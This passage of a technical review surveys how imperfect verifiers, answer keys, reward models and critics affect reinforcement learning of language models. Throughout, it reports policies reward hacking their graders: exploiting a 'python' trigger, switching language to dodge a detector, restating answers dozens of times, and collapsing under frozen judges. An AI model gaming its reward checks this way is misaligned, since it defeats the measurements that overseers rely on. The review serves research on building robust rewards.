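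Systematic false negatives were much less dangerous, because the policy could get more reward by avoiding them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so it initially rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. The policy can only do this if the error is avoidable. If a verifier rejects every answer to a certain type of question, the policy can't learn from those questions.

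### How often a perfect verifier has to step in

Using a perfect verifier at every step may be impractical, so Egashira and colleagues tried alternating it with a faulty one. When they used the perfect verifier once every 10 steps, training that had plateaued was only delayed. With the "python" trigger, the policy still collapsed on that schedule, though a little more slowly. Preventing the collapse required using the perfect verifier every second step.

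In most cases the policy kept using the trigger after the rescue. It learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, which satisfied both verifiers. The faulty verifier then contributed no signal because it accepted everything, so nearly all useful learning came from the steps with the perfect verifier. A policy trained this way can be accurate, but the faulty verifier's score doesn't measure its accuracy.

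The pattern of delay, plateau and collapse held across three random seeds, in a 32-billion-parameter model and with two other training algorithms. The task was simple arithmetic, though, and the researchers added the errors themselves. Real verifiers can have several interacting flaws, and policies have also found ways to exploit learned judges during training.

### Wrong answer keys and weak tests

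Mistakes in an answer key are also systematic, but the policy can't create more of them by changing how it writes. The damage depends on how many questions have a wrong key and how likely the policy is to give those wrong answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested keys made from a model's own mistakes. They started with an earlier study's dataset of supposedly incorrect answers and found that 16.4 percent were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had missed an equivalent form.

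After removing these, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems whose answer keys were all wrong. The model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on mathematics tests than one trained on correct keys, and no better than one rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. It beat the untrained model when each had a single attempt per problem, but with several attempts it was less likely to find a correct answer at least once, which suggests that training had narrowed its range of approaches.

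The result also holds for human mistakes. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and had to correct 62 percent of them. Five models were each 5 to 12 percent less accurate when trained on the uncorrected examples than on the corrected ones.

Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect verifier good enough, while Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two claims by pointing out that they concern different kinds of error. Reversed verdicts partly cancel out if they change each time the model sees a problem. A wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time, and if the key comes from the model's own mistakes, the model already tends to give that answer. The results also differ less at similar error rates than the titles suggest, since performance fell by only about 1.5 points when 10 percent of the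 keys were wrong. A trigger such as "python" is more dangerous than either kind of error because its error rate grows as the policy learns.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found that repeated errors don't always cause a measurable loss. The experiment compared two sets of tests for the same 250 Python tasks, one with about three tests per task and the other with about 105. A wrong program that passes the smaller set will pass it every time. Zhang fixed the main comparison in advance, including how large a difference would count as harmful, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each set, for 400 steps per run.

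The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. The upper bound on the performance loss was 0.75 points, within the preset margin of 1.5. About half of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger set of tests were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty extra tests.

The policy apparently never learned to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewards going to false positives didn't grow after the first steps, and untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output. A correct program and a wrong one that both pass get the same advantage, so nothing favors the wrong one. The result was similar in two other model families. However, even with the better tests, training improved performance on new tasks by only 2 or 3 points, so there was little improvement for weak tests to prevent. Larger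 models, or models trained for longer, might still learn to exploit the weak tests.

Zhang also offers a low-compute way to find weak tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran those that passed the original tests against the larger set. The results predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

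### Correcting for known error rates

An engineer who knows the error rates can try to undo their effect on the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe two methods by Cai and colleagues. The backward correction solves the formula for the true reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − f) / J

With f = 0.2 and n = 0.3, an accepted answer counts as 1.6 and a rejected one as −0.4. Correct answers then average 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0, as they should. But dividing by J multiplies the variance by 1/J², which is 4 here and 100 when J is 0.1.

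The forward correction avoids this division and needs only the false-negative rate. It can give accepted answers a weight of n and rejected ones a weight of −(1 − n). Correct answers then have an average weight of (1 − n) × n − n × (1 − n) = 0 for any f, and wrong ones average −J. In the example, a wrong answer averages −0.5, so the policy moves away from it half as fast as it would under a perfect verifier.

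In this simple form, both corrections subtract a constant from the reward, and the backward correction also rescales it. The constant acts as a baseline and the rescaling changes the step size, so neither alters the direction of the average update. Egashira and colleagues also describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. GRPO's normalization would cancel such changes, so Cai and colleagues apply the corrections after normalization.

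These methods have helped when their assumptions roughly held. Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10 percent of rejected answers to a small second verifier. When the main checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* also uses estimated error rates. With learned reward models, it reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding.

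Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction failed against wrong answer keys, even with the true error rates. With half the keys wrong, it and four other algorithmic improvements did about as well as ordinary GRPO and stayed more than 3 points below training on clean data. A correction based on an average error rate can't single out the questions with wrong keys, or the answers that contain "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either method on an error that a policy can exploit. For wrong keys, the remedy that worked was rechecking the labels.

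### When a bad verifier seems to help

According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, a random reward shouldn't improve a model, because J is zero. Yet random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B most of the improvement on MATH-500 that correct ones did. Gupta and Joshi set out three competing explanations:

- The limit on policy changes in GRPO may strengthen habits the model already has, including a useful habit of reasoning in code.
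- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6 percent of MATH-500, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.
- The model may simply be strong enough at the task to benefit from almost any training. Supporters of this view argue that the limit's effect is too small to matter, and they found gains in other model families too.

The second explanation fits the finding that the gains largely disappeared on a newer contest, AIME 2025. But memorized questions may not explain all the gains. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), models also improved under random rewards on some logic tasks they were already suited to, which suggests that prior ability matters even without a leaked test. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that earlier training matters. After further pretraining on mathematical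 text, a Llama model responded to reinforcement learning much as Qwen does.

Zhu and Kang re-checked the data and found that about a sixth of the "incorrect" answer keys were right, which partly explains the large gains the earlier study also reported with those keys. Once the correct keys are removed, every remaining key is wrong, so n = 1 and J = −f, which can't be positive. The model still improved on single attempts, but no more than it did when the reward checked only for a boxed answer, so learning to present an answer in the expected form was apparently enough to produce the gain.

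Plesner and colleagues' experiment contains a similar case. With half of the groups reversed, the test results carried no useful information on average, but the best score still averaged 0.599, up from 0.487 before training. The reversals did not affect one part of the reward, a penalty for answers without a properly marked block of code. Without the clean runs, which reached 0.900, someone could easily have mistaken the 11-point gain for evidence that the verifier worked.

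## Reward models and judges held fixed: why accuracy is not enough

Many tasks, such as writing a summary or giving advice, have no answer key or test suite, so the reward usually comes from a reward model or a judge. In the simplest set-up, the reward model or judge stays frozen while the policy trains. Developers often choose it by its accuracy, which is how often it picks the better of two answers in a test set. But accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, and the policy soon gives answers unlike those in the test set.

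### Why true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy trains for too long against an imperfect reward model. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they treated the score of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

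One of their two methods was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far this moves the policy from its start by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in true reward followed

gain = d(a − bd)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2 and is gone at d = 4. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives the number of samples needed to reach each distance:

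| Distance d | Samples n | Gain in true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 147 | 1 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0 |

The proxy score keeps rising the whole time, so the decline can't be detected from it. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

For PPO, the other method, the gain followed d(a − b log d). This curve also rises and falls, but the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance instead of twice. PPO also moved the policy much further from its start to achieve the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

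Random scoring errors can't explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average then has an expected true reward 1 point above average, and one that scores 10 above has an expected true reward 5 above. Choosing higher-scoring answers always helps, but only half as much as the scores suggest. For true reward to fall, the errors must get worse as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because the policy's answers become unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers in the training data are always better, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

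True reward peaked higher with larger reward models. A larger policy gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting policy. A KL penalty stopped the policy from moving as far but did not improve the true reward at any given distance, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may depend on their training settings.

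They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons were equally robust, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. Held-out loss may therefore be a reasonable guide to robustness when the reward models are built in the same way and trained on the same kind of data.

### How much more preference data helps

Later work has confirmed the rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments as the true reward. The PPO formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

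Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence from the starting policy and σ the standard deviation of true reward among answers, they prove that in a simplified model

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

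Here p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data provide no information about any others. At best, the policy can pick the top answer from those 2pM, and the maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows very slowly with the number of draws. With p = 1, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises this limit by only 37 percent, from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

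The test of this prediction used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak true reward closely followed a straight line in √(log M), which explained 99.2 percent of the variation for the smallest proxy. A line in log M explained nearly as much, 99.0 percent, but the square root fit better for the larger proxies. A line in M explained only 57 percent. The pattern also held when the preferences were noisy enough to change a third of the labels.

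The theorem suggests letting the KL divergence grow to about log(pM), so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence. But nobody knows p exactly. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train a policy. PPO can reach the same divergence with much less improvement, so their rule is not yet a stopping rule for PPO. The formula gives an upper bound on the gain but does not predict the later fall.

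### A perfect ranking with almost equal scores

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but a policy gradient also depends on the gaps between them. In the 7 × 8 example, suppose a reward model gives 0.501 to the answer 56 and 0.500 to the answer 54. The ranking is correct, but the average update falls from 0.21 to 0.21 × 0.001 = 0.00021, so training still moves in the right direction but a thousand times more slowly.

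Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the relevant quantity reward variance. This is the variance of the rewards among the answers the policy gives to the same question, and it differs from the variance of the gradient estimate, which a baseline reduces. They prove that if the average reward variance is low at the start, neither the proxy reward nor the true reward can rise quickly. The minimum time for a given improvement grows as

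1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum time ten times as long. A small gradient at the start would not be enough to prove this, because the gradient might grow quickly once training began. The proof shows that low reward variance also limits how fast the gradient can grow.

They also prove that a very inaccurate reward model can train a policy faster than a perfect one. For example, a reward model could score 1,000 possible answers by giving the best one a 1 and the others scores near 0, in reverse order of quality. It would correctly rank only the 999 pairs that include the best answer, out of 499,500, so its accuracy would be 0.2 percent. But the large gap between the best answer's score and the rest would train the policy to give the best answer, and would do so quickly if the policy already gives that answer fairly often. The result covers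 a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer, and assumes exact gradients.

In their main experiment, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong public reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. A sixth proxy kept the true reward's ranking but shrank its scores to a thousandth of their size on half the questions. They then put all the reward models on the same overall scale, so the variances in the table are comparable.

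| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

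The reward model with perfect ranking but shrunken scores raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy even raised true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, though, true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell. Proxies that were accurate on the dataset but not on the policy's own answers trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

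Reward variance alone does not reliably predict the early gain in true reward, though. The correlation was 0.83 in the main experiment but only 0.26 to 0.41 in four variations with a smaller policy. Averaging variance with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94 in the main experiment and 0.73 to 0.89 in three of the variations, but in the fourth it was just 0.29. Each figure comes from a handful of reward models, including the one built to have unusually low variance.

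The best reward model also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models. RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced the largest true gain for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with basic fine-tuning, but the smallest, by a narrow margin, for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. A single leaderboard therefore can't rank reward models correctly for every policy. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest proxy gains but not the largest true ones, because it was less accurate.

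### Does GRPO solve the problem?

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes differences in scale, so scores of 0.501 and 0.500 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. GRPO would therefore undo the shrinking in Razin and colleagues' sixth reward model, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the divisor. They trained with that model only under RLOO, a related method that does not divide by the standard deviation, so they did not test this.

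The division doesn't help when the policy rarely gives the answers that the reward model scores differently. Suppose only one answer gets a higher score, and the policy gives it 1 percent of the time. A group of eight answers then has a 92 percent chance of not containing it, in which case all eight scores are equal and there is no difference to divide.

The division enlarges errors, as did the batch normalization that Qi and colleagues dropped. If answers' scores differ by 0.001 because of quality and by 0.01 because of irrelevant wording, most of the advantage reflects the wording.

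Razin and colleagues used GRPO with the public reward models, and which one worked best still depended on the policy. GRPO probably solves the problem of small scores, but not the problem of a reward model whose scores don't distinguish between the policy's usual answers. Some developers leave out the division. Gupta and Joshi describe one such variant, Dr. GRPO, which would again learn slowly from small but correct differences in reward.

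### More accurate verifiers do not always train better policies

Similar problems arise when the reward is only a verdict of right or wrong. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested rule-based checkers and language models as verifiers on a fixed set of mathematical answers, then used these verifiers in training.

The rule-based verifiers were almost always right when they accepted an answer, but they rejected many correct ones. For example, one rejected 45° because the answer key listed π/4. On one difficult dataset, the simplest verifier accepted only 78 percent of correct answers. Recall, the share of correct answers accepted, also tended to fall as the models being graded got stronger.

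Huang and colleagues therefore built hybrid verifiers, in which a language model rechecks only the answers that the rules reject. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on two mathematics datasets and one general science dataset. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Precision and recall cover only the rechecked answers and are averaged over four mathematics datasets. The last three columns show the policy's best test score.

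| Verifier | Precision | Recall | DeepScaleR (maths) | Skywork-OR1 (maths) | WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules alone | – | – | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and an untrained 1.5B model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Rules and the same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules and general-verifier, a specialist 1.5B model | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

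Adding a language model often helped, and the most accurate verifier gave the best results on two datasets. However, fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter model to verify answers made it more accurate but produced a worse policy. On the science dataset, that policy scored slightly below the untrained model's 36.4. This was hard to predict from the fixed test on DeepScaleR answers, where the complete hybrid system had a recall of 96.8 percent before the fine-tuning and 97.3 percent after it, with a precision of about 98 percent in both cases.

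These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they understate the damage. After about 450 training steps on DeepScaleR, the fine-tuned verifier's rewards surged while a separate assessment by GPT-4o fell, and the policy's test performance then collapsed. A policy can eventually learn to give mostly answers that a judge wrongly accepts. The verifier's rewards and GPT-4o's assessment also diverged on the other datasets, at around step 400 in mathematics and step 200 in science.

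Huang and colleagues got better results from a discriminative verifier, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training, and the policy's score on a mathematics contest was still rising at the end. This may be because the verifier writes no reasoning for the policy's answer to influence. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter verifier also held up through training, but it did badly in separate robustness tests, so a stronger policy might have learned to exploit it.

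Rule-based verifiers are safer in this respect, but they still hurt training when they reject correct answers. The 2.3-point gap between rules alone and the untrained hybrid did not close with more training. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result from another study, in which correcting wrongful rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. The benefit seems to depend on the task. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier mattered more when answers were harder to check. Many DeepScaleR answers are plain numbers, which rules can usually check.

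These outcomes are hard to predict partly because almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier without reference answers caught 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a stronger one. It also rejected 49 percent of correct answers in the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6 percent in the easiest. An average over such a test set is a poor guide to the verifier's error rate on the problems where a policy still needs to improve.

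### When the rubric is wrong

For open-ended tasks, developers often give a judge a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. Gupta and Joshi distinguish between a judge that applies the criteria wrongly and criteria that are themselves misspecified. The total error is the sum of the two:

judge's score − true quality = (judge's score − correct score under the rubric) + (correct score under the rubric − true quality)

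Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives points for naming a likely cause, explaining it clearly and suggesting a follow-up, but none for giving a safe dose. An answer with a dangerous dose deserves 2 points out of 10, but earns 8 if the judge applies the rubric correctly. A careless judge might give it 7. The judge's error is −1, the rubric's error is +6 and the total is +5. Replacing this judge with one that applies the rubric perfectly would raise the total error to +6.

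Comparing the judge with a stronger one that uses the same rubric can reveal the first kind of error but not the second, because both judges would overlook the dose. Experts can find the second kind only by assessing the answers without the rubric. The gold-model experiments cannot reveal the second kind either, because they treat the gold score as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as their main limitation and note that human labellers can also prefer answers that only appear to do what they want.

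## Fixed or retrained: arbiters that learn alongside the policy

A frozen reward model can be accurate at first and later reward bad answers, because training moves the policy towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. The obvious remedy is to retrain the arbiter on the policy's new answers, but this adds a second learner. Each learner's target then depends on the other, so the pair can be unstable even if either would be stable alone.

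### A referee trained against the learner

The best-known example of an arbiter that learns alongside the learner is the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A generator produces samples, such as images, and the discriminator learns to tell them apart from real ones. The generator is trained to raise the discriminator's score for its samples, while the discriminator is trained to lower that score, so the arbiter's objective opposes the learner's.

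Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduce this contest to one parameter on each side. All the real data sit at the point 0, and the generator puts all its output at the point t. The discriminator gives any point x the score s × x, so real data score 0 and generated data score st. In the simplest, linear version, the generator tries to increase st and the discriminator tries to decrease it. With step size h, one simultaneous update gives

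new t = t + hs

new s = s − ht

The solution is t = 0 and s = 0, where the generated data match the real data and the discriminator scores every point the same. The squared distance from this solution after an update is

(t + hs)² + (s − ht)² = (1 + h²)(t² + s²)

With h = 0.1, the squared distance from the solution grows by 1 percent a step. If the pair starts at t = 1 and s = 0, the discriminator lowers s, which pushes the generator back towards 0. But by the time t reaches 0, about 16 steps later, s is strongly negative, so the generator overshoots. After 63 steps the pair has completed one loop around the solution and is 37 percent further from it than at the start. Smaller steps slow this outward spiral but can't stop it, because h² is always positive. If the two take turns, so that the generator responds to the discriminator's latest update, the pair stops spiralling outward but circles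 the solution forever.

Mescheder and colleagues show that a penalty on the discriminator's slope can fix this. With a penalty of strength 1, the discriminator's update becomes

new s = s − h(t + s)

The extra term pulls s back towards zero by 10 percent a step. The pair still circles, but its distance from the solution now shrinks by about 4.6 percent a step on average. One full circle takes about 69 steps, after which 4 percent of the distance remains. Penalties of this kind also provably make more general GANs converge, under certain conditions, if training starts close enough to a solution.

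In this example, training the referee faster helps only with the penalty. Without it, making the discriminator's steps five times as large causes the squared distance to grow by about 5 percent a step instead of 1 percent. The discriminator has no best response, because it can always lower st further by making s more extreme. With the penalty, the best response to any t is s = −t. A faster discriminator stays close to that value and steadily pulls the generator towards 0. With steps five times as large, the pair no longer circles, and its distance from 0 shrinks by about 14 percent a step. If the penalty is too strong, as at strength 10 with the original step size, the discriminator hardly reacts to the generator, and the distance shrinks by only about 1 percent a step.

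Konda and Tsitsiklis's two-speed proof for critics relies on a similar condition, since a critic also has a definite best answer for each policy.

### Two frozen arbiters that failed

Most retrained arbiters for language models are refitted to outside evidence about which answers are correct, so they too have a definite target and are not opponents in this sense. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared a frozen reward model with one retrained in this way. The reward model reads a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and returns a score between 0 and 1. It was 89.4 percent accurate on a test of verifiers, ahead of a competitor about six times its size. They used the reward model to train two small language models with GRPO on 10,000 mathematics problems. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

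| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 54.6 | 74.1 | 29.6 | 50.4 |
| Rule-based checker | 57.6 | 76.4 | 34.2 | 56.6 |
| Frozen reward model | 29.7 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 36.3 |
| Retrained reward model | 58.1 | 77.0 | 34.9 | 57.1 |

With the frozen model, the Qwen policy's accuracy on MATH-500 began to collapse around step 120, while the reward jumped to nearly 1. With the retrained model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

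The retraining depends on a rule-based checker. In a preliminary test, 96 percent of the answers it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63 percent of all correct answers. At each step, Hong and colleagues take an answer that the checker accepts and have a language model rewrite it to reach a wrong result. The reward model then learns to score the original above the rewritten version. The two versions share most of their wording, so a phrase that had been earning undeserved reward would probably appear in both and wouldn't help the reward model tell them apart. This may be why retraining prevented reward hacking, but Hong and colleagues did not test that explanation.

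The reward model's accuracy on the fixed verifier test stayed near 89.7 percent throughout, almost the same as the frozen model's, so that test alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer the retrained model. Retraining rescued the learned reward, but averaged over five tests, it gained only about half a point on these problems over the rule-based checker alone, which used simple rules and an answer key.

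Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, report an even more complete collapse. Their model refines numerical representations of all the words together, usually over 64 steps, instead of writing one word after another, and converts them into text only at the end. A critic predicts from a half-finished answer whether a program will accept the final text. The update uses the slope of the critic's prediction to calculate how each number should change to raise that prediction, then adjusts the policy to produce that change.

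Researchers tested several critics on Game24, a puzzle in which the model has to make 24 from four numbers. The policy solved 44 percent of the puzzles before reinforcement learning.

| Critic during training | Correlation with true outcome at the start | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output layers retrained | 0.93 | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| Whole network retrained | 0.93 | 49.7% | 49.3% |
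| Frozen | 0.93 | 49.3% | 0.5% |
| Output layers retrained, without fine-tuned features | 0.65 | 51.7% | 13.4% |
| Output layers retrained, with part of the input missing | 0.53 | 47.0% | 12.9% |

The frozen critic's predictions approached certainty while the policy's true success rate fell almost to zero. The same critic produced the best result when its output layers were retrained, so its initial accuracy could not have predicted the failure. Retraining did not fix the weaker critics. They had too little information about the outcome, and refitting their output layers couldn't add more.

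Retraining the whole critic prevented collapse but gave a much smaller gain than retraining only its output layers. Han and colleagues had chosen to retrain only those layers partly because changing the whole network would shift the policy's objective between updates. The fixed features may act a little like the penalty in the GAN example by limiting how much the arbiter can change, although the experiment doesn't test this.

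The retraining is also fairly gentle. After each policy update, the critic takes two small steps on a store of 16,384 past states, which covers the most recent 512 iterations of a 1,500-iteration run. Every ten iterations, a check measures how well the critic ranks successes above failures among the newest 256 states. If the score is below 0.9 (0.5 is chance), the critic takes eight extra steps. The critic can therefore lag behind the policy, but not so far that it stops ranking the policy's successes above its failures.

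Han and colleagues also measured how far a policy can safely follow a fixed critic. They moved the starting policy once in the direction the critic recommended, and measured the step as a fraction of the distance a normal training run covers. On Game24, a step of half that distance raised accuracy by 4.4 points, while a full-length step lowered it by 1.2 points, with an error range that included zero. On Countdown, a similar number puzzle, the full-length step gained 3.9 points, so the safe distance seems to depend on the task.

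### A frozen critic that stayed stable

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, got stable training from a frozen learned arbiter, although the results above suggest that freezing one is a poor choice. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter policy and its critic on mathematics with an ordinary verifier. They then froze the critic from step 800 of that run and used it as the only source of reward to train the policy checkpoint from step 700.

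The critic's raw score had a flaw that a policy could exploit. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones scored lower. In an early run that used the raw score as the reward, answers shrank by 73 percent within 100 steps and accuracy fell by 17 points. Li and colleagues therefore added two safeguards:

- A correction for length, estimated separately for right and wrong answers so that it didn't remove the difference between them.
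- A threshold of about 0.52, which turned the corrected score into a reward of 1 or 0.

They fitted both once, using 512 answers from the starting policy, and the resulting verdicts agreed with the verifier on 93.4 percent of those answers. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2026, a contest of 30 problems. The starting policy scored 21.2 percent on it.

| Reward | Steps | Change in answer length | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
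| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier | 300 | Almost none | 25.0% | 21.7% |
| Critic's score, no length correction | 87 | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| Critic's score, with length correction | 257 | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |
| Critic's yes-or-no verdict (average of three runs) | 310–378 | Within 13% | 25.7% | 21.2% |

The corrected score produced the highest peak of any run, then lost all of its gain. By the end, the policy was stating its answer an average of 68 times per response, up from about two. The yes-or-no verdict had a lower peak, but none of its three runs collapsed. Suppose a correct answer scores 0.80 and a shorter version of it scores 0.85. If the reward equals the score, the policy has an incentive to shorten the answer. With a threshold of 0.52, both versions get a reward of 1, so that incentive disappears.

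However, stability is easier to achieve when the policy has little left to learn. Training with the verifier raised the policy's average score on four tests only from 40.0 to 41.8 percent, and training on the critic's verdicts raised it to 41.1 percent.

The frozen verdict also became less reliable. At the start, it accepted 0.5 to 1 percentage points more answers than the verifier did. By step 300, the gap had grown to between 4.5 and 5.4 points, while the share of training answers that were truly correct rose only from about 52 percent to 53 or 54. Most of the rise in the proxy reward therefore did not come from more correct answers. When the verifier scored a random half of the answers, the gap ended at only 1.3 points.

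Throughout these runs, the critic ranked correct answers above wrong ones about as well as it had at the start, but the best threshold drifted. Occasionally refitting the threshold might therefore be enough to keep such a critic usable, but Li and colleagues did not try this during a run.

### Why one survived and the others did not

No experiment transfers one factor at a time between these three systems, so any explanation of the difference is partly conjecture. The threshold is the best-supported explanation, because Li and colleagues trained with and without it while keeping the critic, the starting policy and the size of the updates the same. Hong and colleagues tried a threshold only with the reward model they were retraining. The average was 57.9 percent with the threshold and 58.0 without it, but this doesn't show whether a threshold would have saved their frozen model.

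A threshold alone isn't enough. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier and the one that accepted any answer containing "python" also gave yes-or-no verdicts, and training collapsed with both. With a threshold, a policy gains nothing by raising an accepted answer's score further, but it can still find wrong answers that the arbiter accepts.

How the policy learns from the arbiter may also matter. With PPO or GRPO, the policy learns only from the scores of answers it has produced, so it has to come across a flaw by chance before it can exploit it. Han and colleagues' policy follows the critic's slope, which can point directly towards states the critic overrates, including ones the policy has never reached. It also maximizes the log-odds of success instead of the probability. When the prediction rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the log-odds rise from 4.6 to 6.9, so there is always more to gain from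 making the critic more certain. This could explain why the collapse was so complete, but they did not train a policy on the same frozen critic with ordinary policy gradient for comparison. Their method can't use a threshold, because a yes-or-no reward has no slope to follow.

GRPO may have worsened the problems with Hong and colleagues' frozen reward model, because it divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges even tiny score differences between correct answers. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they used the corrected score with group-relative advantages, more than 90 percent of answers were hitting the length limit by step 150, compared with step 231 when the critic also served as the baseline. They ran each setup only once.

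The number of training steps doesn't explain the difference, since Li and colleagues' runs stayed stable for more than twice as many steps as the frozen reward model in *Cooper* took to fail. A more plausible factor is how far the policy moves from the arbiter's training data. Li and colleagues' critic had learned from the same policy's answers at almost the same stage of training, whereas the reward model in *Cooper* had learned from the answers of 11 other language models. If this distance explains the difference, the growing gap between the critic's verdicts and the verifier's suggests that Li and colleagues' runs might eventually have failed too.

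### Keeping feedback suited to the learner

Retraining can also be worthwhile when there is no sign of collapse, because a stronger policy may need different feedback. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter critic to write advice on drafts of creative writing and research reports, which a policy of the same size then revised. The critic earned a reward if its advice identified a real weakness, the policy followed the advice, and that aspect of the draft improved. Finally, the researchers trained the policy to prefer its better revisions to its original drafts.

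One version trained the critic on 6,000 prompts and then the policy on 6,000 pairs of drafts and revisions. Another split the same totals into three rounds so that the critic could adapt to the improved policy. On a writing test, the policy's score rose from 72.3 to 76.0 with one round and to 76.7 with three. In a blind comparison of 49 pairs of answers, human raters preferred the three-round version 36 times and the single-round version 5 times, with 8 ties.

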